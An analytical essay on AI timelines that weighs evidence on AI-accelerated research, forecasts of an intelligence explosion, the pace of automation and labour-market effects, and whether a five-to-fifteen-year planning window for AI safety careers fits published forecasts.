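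The long delays apply mainly to jobs that depend on rare events or personal trust. Much office work consists of tasks that a new employee learns within months, so AI with human-like learning could probably do most of that work long before it could run Apple. In this respect, "most human work" is an easier target than TED-AI, which has to match top experts at virtually everything. If "most human work" includes manual work, however, progress in robotics could take longer than either.

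### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes written largely by AI rose from about 44% to 91%, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88% of changes still needed people to guide the AI repeatedly or do some of the work themselves.

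These findings are compatible. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time, a tool that makes it instantaneous can only double the researcher's output. If supervising the tool takes half as long as programming used to, output rises by only a third. Slow experiments would reduce the gain further. The overall pace of progress may not change visibly until AI can also do the supervising.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in November, when he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains and its release of four models in five weeks. But Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. According to Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, he had said a few days earlier that AI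 agents were planning and evaluating some of the experiments for the next Gemini model, but that the company was still some way from recursive self-improvement.

Kavukcuoglu probably used the term to mean AI assistance in one interview and a loop without people in the other. AI may also have started to help more after the company collected the data for its October report, since three of the four models came later. Still, the report's measurement deserves more weight until the company publishes a newer one, because it was systematic, while the interview comment was a general remark by someone with products to promote.

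The main evidence for a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. But assuming that it compounds amounts to assuming that the feedback loop already works.

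*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts from 2024 onwards, offers another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's pace of improvement rose by a similar amount only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have reached the same turning point later. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again on top of reasoning training, one would expect some company's models to be improving at four times the original rate, but none are.

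### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another kind of evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, which it published in November. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. OpenAI tested all the models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by 2% a year and now falls by 14%.

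This change is striking because each further reduction in loss normally takes much more computing power than the last. It could be an early sign of AI speeding up research, but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that a more ordinary explanation should be the default. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. That research may have let the company use chips that it couldn't use effectively before.

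Two years of progress at the old rate would lower the loss by only 0.044, while nine months at the new rate lower it by about 0.12. This seems to count against gw's explanation, but the old rate includes the years when pretraining had stalled, so it understates normal progress. With so few recent models, it is hard to tell a one-off recovery from a lasting acceleration. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again in 2027, once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

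The faster fall in loss has not brought equally fast growth in what the models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why loss breaks with its earlier trend while the ECI and another index of capability do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Loss wouldn't capture this difference, because it measures prediction before reinforcement learning has taught a model to reason at length. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also warns that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

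Better text prediction contributes to an intelligence explosion only if it makes AI better at research. The loss data are therefore weaker evidence than the factor of seven suggests. They also can't be used to separate the improvement due to AI from that due to OpenAI's staff or extra chips.

### How likely is an explosion before 2029?

Erdil puts the chance of an explosion within three years at 10–20% (Patel's introduction gives his estimate as about 20% before 2029), well below Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50%. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that AI could keep finding such large improvements with the same chips and data.

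His median for full automation is still 2040, meaning he sees a 50% chance of it by then. If an early explosion would lead to full automation by 2040, it accounts for 10 to 20 percentage points of that 50%, and slower progress or a later explosion accounts for the other 30 to 40. So even someone who rejects a sudden explosion can think full automation is reasonably likely within 14 years.

Patel has moved much closer to Kokotajlo. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Apart from mathematics, signs that companies were delegating more of their research to AI influenced him. Claude led over 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.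 At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 at the end of August. These figures measure how much companies use AI, which can rise a long way before research gets much faster.

Patel's forecast also requires a smaller speed-up than the one Erdil doubts. Patel imagines a year with as much progress as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would be a sixfold speed-up. The scenario Erdil doubts, ten years' progress in six months, would be a twentyfold one. In the formula that limits the gain to about 30 times, a sixfold speed-up takes 100 times as much research labour, while a twentyfold one takes about 100,000 times as much. Scarce computing power is therefore a much stronger objection to the scenario Erdil doubts than to Patel's. The objection that other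 fields need data from the world applies to both. Patel says today's AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos, and he concedes that it is still worse than people at almost everything.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

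## If AI could do most work, how fast would that work be automated?

Estimates range from a few years to several decades, and much of that gap would remain even if everyone agreed on how fast AI will improve. 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* describes a scenario in which billions of AI remote workers exist within a few years of the first advanced systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan expect the transformative effects to take decades because diffusion, the spread of a working technology into use across the economy, is slow. They think this argument holds however quickly AI itself advances.

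Both could be right about different jobs. Office work that people already send to one another as files could change within a few years, while work that needs a robot, a licence or a customer's trust would probably take much longer.

### From a capable system to an automated job

An employer who wants to automate a job with AI faces several obstacles, and better AI would help with some much more than others.

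| Obstacle | Why it takes time | Would better AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | If a system is wrong 5% of the time, someone has to find the errors | Yes |
| Running cost | A system may cost more to run than the wage it saves | Yes, because efficient software needs fewer chips |
| Robots | Manual jobs need machines, which someone has to build | Partly: designs would improve faster than mines and factories could expand |
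| Reorganisation | Firms have to change procedures and pass on knowledge that nobody wrote down | Partly: AI could plan the changes, but managers would have to accept them |
| Law and liability | Regulators must approve the system, and courts must decide who pays for its mistakes | Only a little |
| Customers | Some people want a human carer, priest or waiter | Hardly at all |

The cost of running AI may not delay automation for long, since successful AI runs on METR's software tasks have cost about 3% of what it would cost to pay people to do the same work.

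As AI improves, obstacles it can't remove soon account for most of the remaining delay. Suppose a job would take 20 years to automate at today's pace, with 12 years spent on product development and reorganisation and eight on legal approval and winning over customers. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to 9.2 years. Even AI that reduced the first part to no time at all would save only another 1.2 years.

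Self-driving cars show how much safety concerns and the law can slow automation. Kapoor and Narayanan say the cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of road testing could exceed the last. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week and, by the company's own analysis, have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Despite that record, California still barred them from freeways that month, after several drove into a construction closure.

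### The case for speed

Once an AI system can do a job, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) summarises, Benjamin Todd imagines 100 million copies of one model, which he compares to the working population of the United States.

There is also a lot of money to be made from automating work. Pay and benefits make up roughly half of American national income. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $100 billion in July 2026, is less than 1% of that. A firm that could fill a $60,000 post for $6,000 would have a strong reason to do so, and might have no choice once its competitors had cut their prices. People have been quick to try AI. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that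 the main AI companies' combined revenue grew more than tenfold in two years.

Automating manual work would require robots, which could help build more robots. 80,000 Hours thinks production could plausibly double every year if AI and robots automated industry. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in ten years, enough to make a large difference to the world's manual work. If each doubling took three years, reaching a billion would take thirty years. The speed therefore depends on how long an automated industry would take to reproduce itself, including its mines and power stations. Nobody has built such an industry yet, so this time is unknown.

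### The case for decades

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers turn it into products. Individuals and firms adopt those products. Finally, the technology spreads through society, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organisation. Each stage has its own speed limit, and developers often have to see how people use a product before they can improve it.

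Their main historical example is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years afterwards electrification hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners who only swapped steam power for electric power gained little. The large gains came when owners rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. They could learn how to do this only by experimenting.

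Steam power was also slow to produce economic gains. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that Britain's gains came only after 1830, because the sectors that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports a lag of almost 50 years before steam raised measured productivity in the United States.

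Kapoor and Narayanan find long delays in AI as well. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because simple models are easier to check. The company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, which had seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. The tool relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

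Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that automation would leave people with nothing to do. When machines take over a task, it gets cheaper, and people move to tasks that machines can't do yet. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. This is partly a recommendation, since they think firms and governments should keep people in charge.

### How each side answers the other

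In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman suggests two replies that people who expect fast change might make. The first is that firms had to reorganise around earlier technologies, but a sufficiently flexible AI could adapt to existing jobs. The second is that even if most firms are cautious, a few start-ups or lightly regulated countries could adopt AI first and outcompete the rest, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws.

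oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the use of history itself. AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but it doesn't follow that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that many of the obstacles lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Competition can also cancel out gains in productivity. If the lawyers on both sides of a case produce twice as many arguments, the court has more to read but may not settle any more disputes. They add that people may not use the AI they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given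 day. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

The electricity example is stronger evidence for slow automation of manual work than of office work. Electrification was slow partly because nobody yet knew the best way to lay out an electric factory, and capable AI might solve such problems quickly. It was also slow because existing buildings and machines were too valuable to scrap, but an insurance office has little equipment of that kind. Its main obstacles would be regulation, old computer systems and its own managers, and a new insurer could avoid the last two.

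### If people must still do a tenth of the work

Even very capable AI may leave some work to people. Suppose each unit of output still needs a fixed share *h* of the human work it originally took, as every airline flight now needs pilots, and AI does the rest without taking up any human time. Output per worker can then rise to at most 1/*h* times its original level.

| Work people must still do | Maximum rise in output per worker | Yearly growth if this takes 10 years | Yearly growth if this takes 40 years |
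|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 10 times | 26% | 6% |
| 1% | 100 times | 58% | 12% |

The gain is smaller if supervising AI also takes time. If people must do 10% of the work and AI cuts the human time spent on the rest to a tenth, output per worker rises by a factor of about 5.3, or 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10).

The limit on output per worker does not limit how many jobs disappear. In the 10% case, everyone could stay employed if customers bought ten times as much, but if they bought only twice as much, employers would need a fifth of their workers. The calculation for the whole economy also assumes that people can move to the work that remains, but a redundant accountant may not be able to become a nurse.

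Radiology is a useful test because people have predicted for years that AI would replace radiologists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Todd notes that employment in the field has grown instead, and that average pay in the US is around $500,000. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, he says. If AI did all of that, each case would take two-thirds as long, so a radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many. Todd estimates a gain of 20–30%, which would mean that AI saves 50–70% of the time spent on images.

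Whether hospitals then need fewer radiologists depends on demand. With a 25% gain in productivity, employment would rise by 4% if the number of scans grew by 30%, but fall by 12% if it grew by 10%. Todd describes a similar pattern in banking. Cash machines halved the staff a branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to open, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only when smartphones let customers bank without visiting a branch.

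Narayanan is less sure that a list of tasks explains what happened in radiology. He doesn't think the profession is expected to grow because of any known ability in which radiologists still beat AI, and he wonders whether a job is more than a bundle of tasks. If Todd is right, radiologists' jobs will be at risk once AI can also explain results to patients and deal with a faulty scanner, but if hospitals mainly want a person to take responsibility, they may keep employing radiologists even then. AI researchers may have been thinking of something similar when they forecast that all occupations would be automated decades after all tasks.

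### Epoch AI's model of growth and wages

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that turns assumptions about AI into projections of growth, investment and automation. It works as a loop:

1. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and supplies more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do.
3. Those workers, together with people, buildings and machines, produce the economy's output.
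4. Part of the output pays for more investment in AI.

This loop can make growth accelerate, since a larger economy can afford more AI. Tasks that AI can't do yet hold growth back, as do the extra costs of expanding factories and data centres quickly. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. They choose all these values, so the model produces a range of scenarios rather than a single forecast.

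Wages in Epoch's model depend on whether it assumes that displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good. According to Qureshi's summary of Todd's interview, wages in the model rise tenfold even after full AGI, then crash some years later, when the technology is fully in use. The bottleneck arithmetic helps explain this. While some tasks still need people and machines do everything else cheaply, human labour is scarce and wages rise. Once AI can do every task, employers won't pay a person more than it costs to run a machine. Todd adds that if AI only ever does 99% of tasks, wages could keep rising indefinitely.

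Several assumptions in Epoch's model probably make automation too fast. A single planner decides all investment to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time, so no firm puts off a worthwhile project because its managers dislike change. Epoch provides optional settings that make the planner less certain or more short-sighted. The model also treats tasks as differing along a single scale and doesn't separate manual from intellectual work, so it can't be used to estimate how much a shortage of robots would slow automation. In the other direction, it leaves out productivity growth that doesn't come from AI.

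### What economists expect

Economists forecast much smaller effects than this kind of feedback loop could produce. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Typical official and private forecasts are 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term. The median respondents also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall only slightly, by about as much as an ageing population would cause.

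The respondents also gave forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and matches them on cost and reliability. Even then, economists expected economic growth of only 3.5% a year. They expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

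These numbers imply very slow diffusion. If growth ran at 3.5% instead of 1.7% for the 20 years after 2030, the economy would end up 42% larger. By the bottleneck arithmetic, AI could produce that gain by taking over about 30% of the work. So economists seem to expect either that people will still be doing most work twenty years after AI can do it, or that something else, such as an energy shortage, will hold growth down.

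Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive. The economists they review differ widely. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give about even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains.

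LEAP's experts fall somewhere between these views. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, 53% of those who had also answered the year before thought AI would most likely matter about as much by 2040 as electricity has. A year earlier, 38% had thought so. That would still be very fast by electricity's standards, since 2040 is only 18 years after ChatGPT's release.

### What has happened so far

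About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing do, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). These figures count any use, so they don't measure how much work AI is doing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

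Occasional use has little effect on productivity. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, assuming that AI saves about a quarter of the time spent on a task. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 8% of all working hours to raise productivity by 2%. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. This was at the low end of the range for the past two years, so any gain from AI is too small to stand out from normal variation.

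Researchers have found the clearest signs of an effect among young workers, though they disagree about the cause. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In 2025, the same economists reported a 13% relative decline, with little effect on older workers.

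*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. Total employment in those occupations, however, has not noticeably dropped. Employers may be adjusting cheaply by slowing recruitment before they dismiss anyone.

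In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). A Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found a fall like the American one, but the fall was not closely linked to which firms had adopted AI. A weak economy could hurt young workers everywhere, since newcomers are affected first when firms stop hiring. AI may well explain part of the American gap, but the Canadian and Danish results are good reasons to doubt that it explains all of it.

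### Is slow adoption today evidence of slow automation later?

It is weak evidence, because even people who think AI will replace most workers within a decade mostly expected little change in employment by 2026.

Today's AI is also harder to fit into a firm than AI that could fully replace a worker. If AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, the firm still needs someone for the tenth. To save on wages, it has to combine the leftover tasks from ten jobs into one, which means rewriting job descriptions and retraining whoever stays. If AI could do all ten tasks, the firm could give it the job unchanged, much as it would hire a remote contractor. The firm's savings could therefore jump once AI can do the last task, even if its abilities had improved smoothly until then.

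Some of the obstacles that slow the adoption of AI now would remain even if AI could do most work. A hospital would need permission to use an AI doctor however good it was, and a new AI worker would have to learn how the firm does things, as new employees do. Slow adoption in medicine and transport is better evidence about the future than slow adoption in marketing, because the obstacles in medicine and transport depend less on the weaknesses of current systems.

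The most informative cases are jobs in which AI can already do nearly everything. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that copywriters and translators had suffered substantial job losses by April 2025, less than two and a half years after ChatGPT came out. Much of this work is freelance and delivered as text, and mistakes in it do little harm, so clients could switch to AI without reorganising anything or getting a regulator's approval.

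## How does a five-to-fifteen-year planning window compare with the forecasts?

A planning window is the period in which planners assume transformative AI will arrive. Counted from December 2026, a five-to-fifteen-year window runs from late 2031 to late 2041. The median dates of AI safety leaders and of Toby Ord fall inside it. The AI Futures Project's latest dates come about four years before it begins, while experts in the broad surveys put most of their probability after it ends.

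### Where the window comes from

The five-to-fifteen-year window is a rule of thumb with no clear author. Published advice and strategy documents in AI safety use several similar windows, most of which start less than five years out.

The closest wording to a five-to-fifteen-year window is in *The case for prioritising AI risks*, which was online by October 2025. In it, 80,000 Hours recommends finding a role that helps reduce risks from AI, "especially over the next 5–10 years". That period includes the next five years, which a five-to-fifteen-year window leaves out. 80,000 Hours puts the most weight on those years, under the heading "The next five years seem crucial", because it thinks the chance of someone building powerful AI is unusually high until around 2030 and declines after that.

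80,000 Hours (2025) had already announced that it would concentrate on AGI because "AGI by 2030 is plausible", which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. "Plausible" is a weaker claim than "more likely than not", and the organisation acknowledged that its new focus was a bet that might not pay off.

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, similarly planned his own career as if he had four years, until 2027, before AGI was close enough to change what he should be working on, and another three, until 2030, before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. The four years were shorter than his own median for that period, while the three were about what he expected, so his plan assumed AGI would arrive sooner than he thought it would.

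*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* uses an even shorter horizon and concludes from this that outsiders without much money, standing or expertise would have little influence on what happens. It leaves the AI safety community off its list of the groups that would matter. The choice of planning window can therefore affect who seems able to help, as well as when.

By May 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was planning with three scenarios instead of one window. According to Qureshi, they ranged from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. A five-to-fifteen-year window starts too late to cover the first scenario and may end too early to cover the last.

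A window of five to fifteen years would have seemed alarmingly early a few years ago. In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who recalls that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years. Many people who still argue for long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, so five to fifteen years has become a moderate estimate.

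### What happens when the window rolls forward?

Someone who adopted the five-to-fifteen-year window in 2023 was planning for 2028 to 2038. Using the same window in December 2026 moves those dates three to four years later, although most forecasters have moved theirs earlier in the meantime.

The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from after the five-to-fifteen-year window to before it in about three and a half years. In February 2023 the median was 2041, and the window ran from 2028 to 2038. In February 2026, as 80,000 Hours reports, the median was 2033, within a window of 2031 to 2041. By the middle of that year it was November 2030, before the window's start in mid-2031.

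An individual's forecast can leave the window much faster. In January 2026, Eli Lifland's median for Automated Coder was mid-2032, about 18 months after the start of a window counted from that month. When Kokotajlo and colleagues updated their forecasts in April, Lifland's median was mid-2030, about nine months before the start of a window counted from April.

A forecast can also leave the window just because time passes. If an event is expected in seven years and the date doesn't change, it will be five years away in two years, and after that it will be too soon for the window. If forecasters also move the date a year earlier every year, the event will be five years away after only one year.

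Moving the planning window a year later each year makes sense only when forecasters are also moving their dates later by about a year per year. Metaculus users moved theirs even faster than that in the year to February 2026, so moving the window then would have looked sensible, but their median moved earlier again within months.

Stating the window as calendar years would have worked better over the whole period. The window counted from 2023, which runs from 2028 to 2038, still includes the latest medians from Metaculus and the safety leaders, and just includes Ord's. A window counted from December 2026 excludes the Metaculus median. The fixed years did better partly by luck, since nobody in 2023 could have known which way the forecasts would move.

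### The forecasts compared

The table splits each forecast's probability into the years before, during and after the window, which is counted from December 2026. No group gave probabilities for exactly these years, so figures marked ≈ are estimates, rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When asked | Median | Before late 2031 | Late 2031 to late 2041 | After late 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
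| AI researchers, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2023 | 2047 | ≈20% | ≈20% | ≈60% |
| AI researchers, full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2023 | 2116 | Under 20% together with the next column | See previous column | Over 80% |
| LEAP experts, AGI | Most panellists agree that AI on sale beats strong professionals at non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | April–May 2026 | ≈2057 (2050 if it happens this century) | ≈5% | ≈20% | ≈75% |
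| Metaculus, AGI | A system passes four tests, one of which involves a physical task | Mid-2026 | November 2030 | ≈55% | ≈30% | ≈15% |
| AI safety leaders, AGI | Machines could fill over 90% of jobs, including manual ones, better and more cheaply | February 2026 | 2033 | ≈40% | ≈45% | ≈15% |
| Toby Ord, transformative AI | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of technological progress | March 2026 | 2038 | ≈25% | ≈35% | ≈40% |
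| AI Futures Project, SAR | A company would choose the AI over the world's best human researchers | November 2026 | 2027 | Over 50% | Under 50% together with the next column | See previous column |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026 | ≈Start of 2028 | At least 35–65% | At most 35–65% together with the next column | See previous column |

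The HLMI estimates come from a straight line between a 20% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047. Those for LEAP, Metaculus, the safety leaders and Ord come from smooth curves drawn through the dates and probabilities each gave. The safety leaders' row describes a typical respondent, not the group's combined forecast.

LEAP's 5% before late 2031 is the least certain figure, because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve before 2039. That is the earliest date the Forecasting Research Institute reports, and it corresponds to a 25% chance if AGI comes this century. A straight line from spring 2026 would give nearly 10% before late 2031. With either figure, about three-quarters of the probability falls after the window, including the 20% chance that the panel will not recognise AGI this century.

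The median for HLMI would fall inside the window if a new survey of researchers put it a little over five years earlier, which is less than it moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median for full automation of labour would have to move about 75 years earlier.

At the other extreme, Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR about four years before the window opens. Their forecast assumes that governments and companies will not agree to a five-year halt. Such an agreement might delay a SAR from 2027 to 2032, just inside the window. Without one, even some people who find the forecast too aggressive expect the decisive progress before 2031. Mowshowitz, for example, would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

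The window best fits the safety leaders' forecasts. The group's median and most of the individual medians fall inside it, though about a quarter of the leaders gave 2031 or earlier. Many people who plan careers in AI safety know these leaders or read their work, so a window like this would understandably seem reasonable to them. But the leaders' question covered manual jobs, and some of the risks they work on could arise before robots can do jobs like waiting tables.

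The window may be more useful to someone concerned with AI's effects on the economy. Suppose AGI arrives in November 2030, the Metaculus median. Metaculus users also forecast conditions five years after AGI, which would be late 2035, well inside the window. Their median forecasts are that about 40% of American adults will have jobs, compared with roughly 60% now, and that the world economy will be growing by 7.4% a year. These forecasts are weak, since only 28 people answered the question about jobs and 35 the one about growth. Still, they illustrate how, on the same timeline, the window could be far too late for work on controlling the first AGI but about right for work on unemployment.

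### Why a window built from medians leaves so much out

A planning window chosen to contain most of several respected forecasters' medians ignores each forecaster's own uncertainty. The years from late 2031 to late 2041 include most of the safety leaders' medians, but a typical leader sees only about a 45% chance that transformative AI will arrive in that period.

Forecasters' ranges are much wider than the planning window, which spans ten years. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 interval for TED-AI, as Ord reads it, runs from about 1 year to 25. Forethought's essay also includes leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, all of which had 80% intervals at least 50 years wide.

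Some simple mathematics shows how much this matters. Assume that a forecaster's distribution is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The window then captures the most probability if the forecaster's median is √(5 × 15), or about 8.7 years away. The share it captures is:

share inside the window = 2Φ(ln √3 / σ) − 1

Here σ measures how spread out the distribution is, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The √3 appears because the window starts at 8.7 years divided by √3 and ends at 8.7 years multiplied by √3.

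| Forecaster's 80% interval, if centred on 8.7 years | σ | Largest possible share inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| End is 3 times as far away as the start | 0.43 | 80% |
| End is 8 times as far away (roughly a typical safety leader) | 0.83 | 49% |
| End is 25 times as far away (as in Ord's reading of Kokotajlo) | 1.26 | 34% |

A forecaster as uncertain as a typical safety leader would put only about half of their probability inside the five-to-fifteen-year window, even if their median were in the best place for it. For the window to hold 80%, their 80% interval would have to run from five to fifteen years. A window that held 80% of a typical safety leader's probability would run from about 2028 to 2046.

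A median can also barely move while the rest of a forecast changes. In early 2025 the median on Barnett's Metaculus question was April 2030, with a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. By mid-2026 the median had moved only seven months later, while the date for a 25% chance had moved 17 months later and the date for a 75% chance had moved 18 months earlier. Metaculus users had come to see both a very early and a very late arrival as less likely, which a planner who checked only the median would have missed.

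Combining whole distributions avoids some of these problems. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when remote jobs would be automated. Only Cotra's median fell between five and fifteen years away, but the three distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks a planner could reasonably average them. The average would include both the early years that Kokotajlo considered likely and the late years that Erdil considered likely.

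## How should uncertain timelines shape career decisions?

Averaging several forecasts still leaves a wide range of possible dates, and people have to decide whether to start work now or train for a better role. People who can already do useful work on AI risk have the strongest reasons to act as if transformative AI will arrive soon. Someone with little experience may do more good by training for a few years first, if the training makes them much more capable.

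### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. One of his reasons is that well-informed people still disagree after years of debate. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly everyone who disagrees sees things less clearly, including people from fields the forecaster knows little about. His other reason is that many of these well-informed people already have broad forecasts themselves.

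Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive doesn't justify a government minister picking whichever credible date is most convenient. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear up won't work either, because it will probably last until transformative AI has begun to arrive.

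Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, which means putting somewhat more effort into that case than its probability alone would justify, because it would catch the world least prepared. He thinks governments and academics do too little of this. But he also wants the people who already work on AI risk to invest more in projects that take five years or longer to pay off, such as:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a movement
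- writing a book or doing foundational research
- completing a PhD or making a major career change
- rising through a government or another large organisation
- training students in AI safety or AI governance

Some of this work compounds. In 2009 Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These successes were picked in hindsight and had at least a decade to grow, so they show what slow work can achieve but are weaker evidence of how it usually turns out.

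Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan, write and publish it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Under Metaculus users' forecast for AGI, it would keep only about 45%. Even then, the book would be the better choice if it was worth three times as much as the alternative before this discount. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

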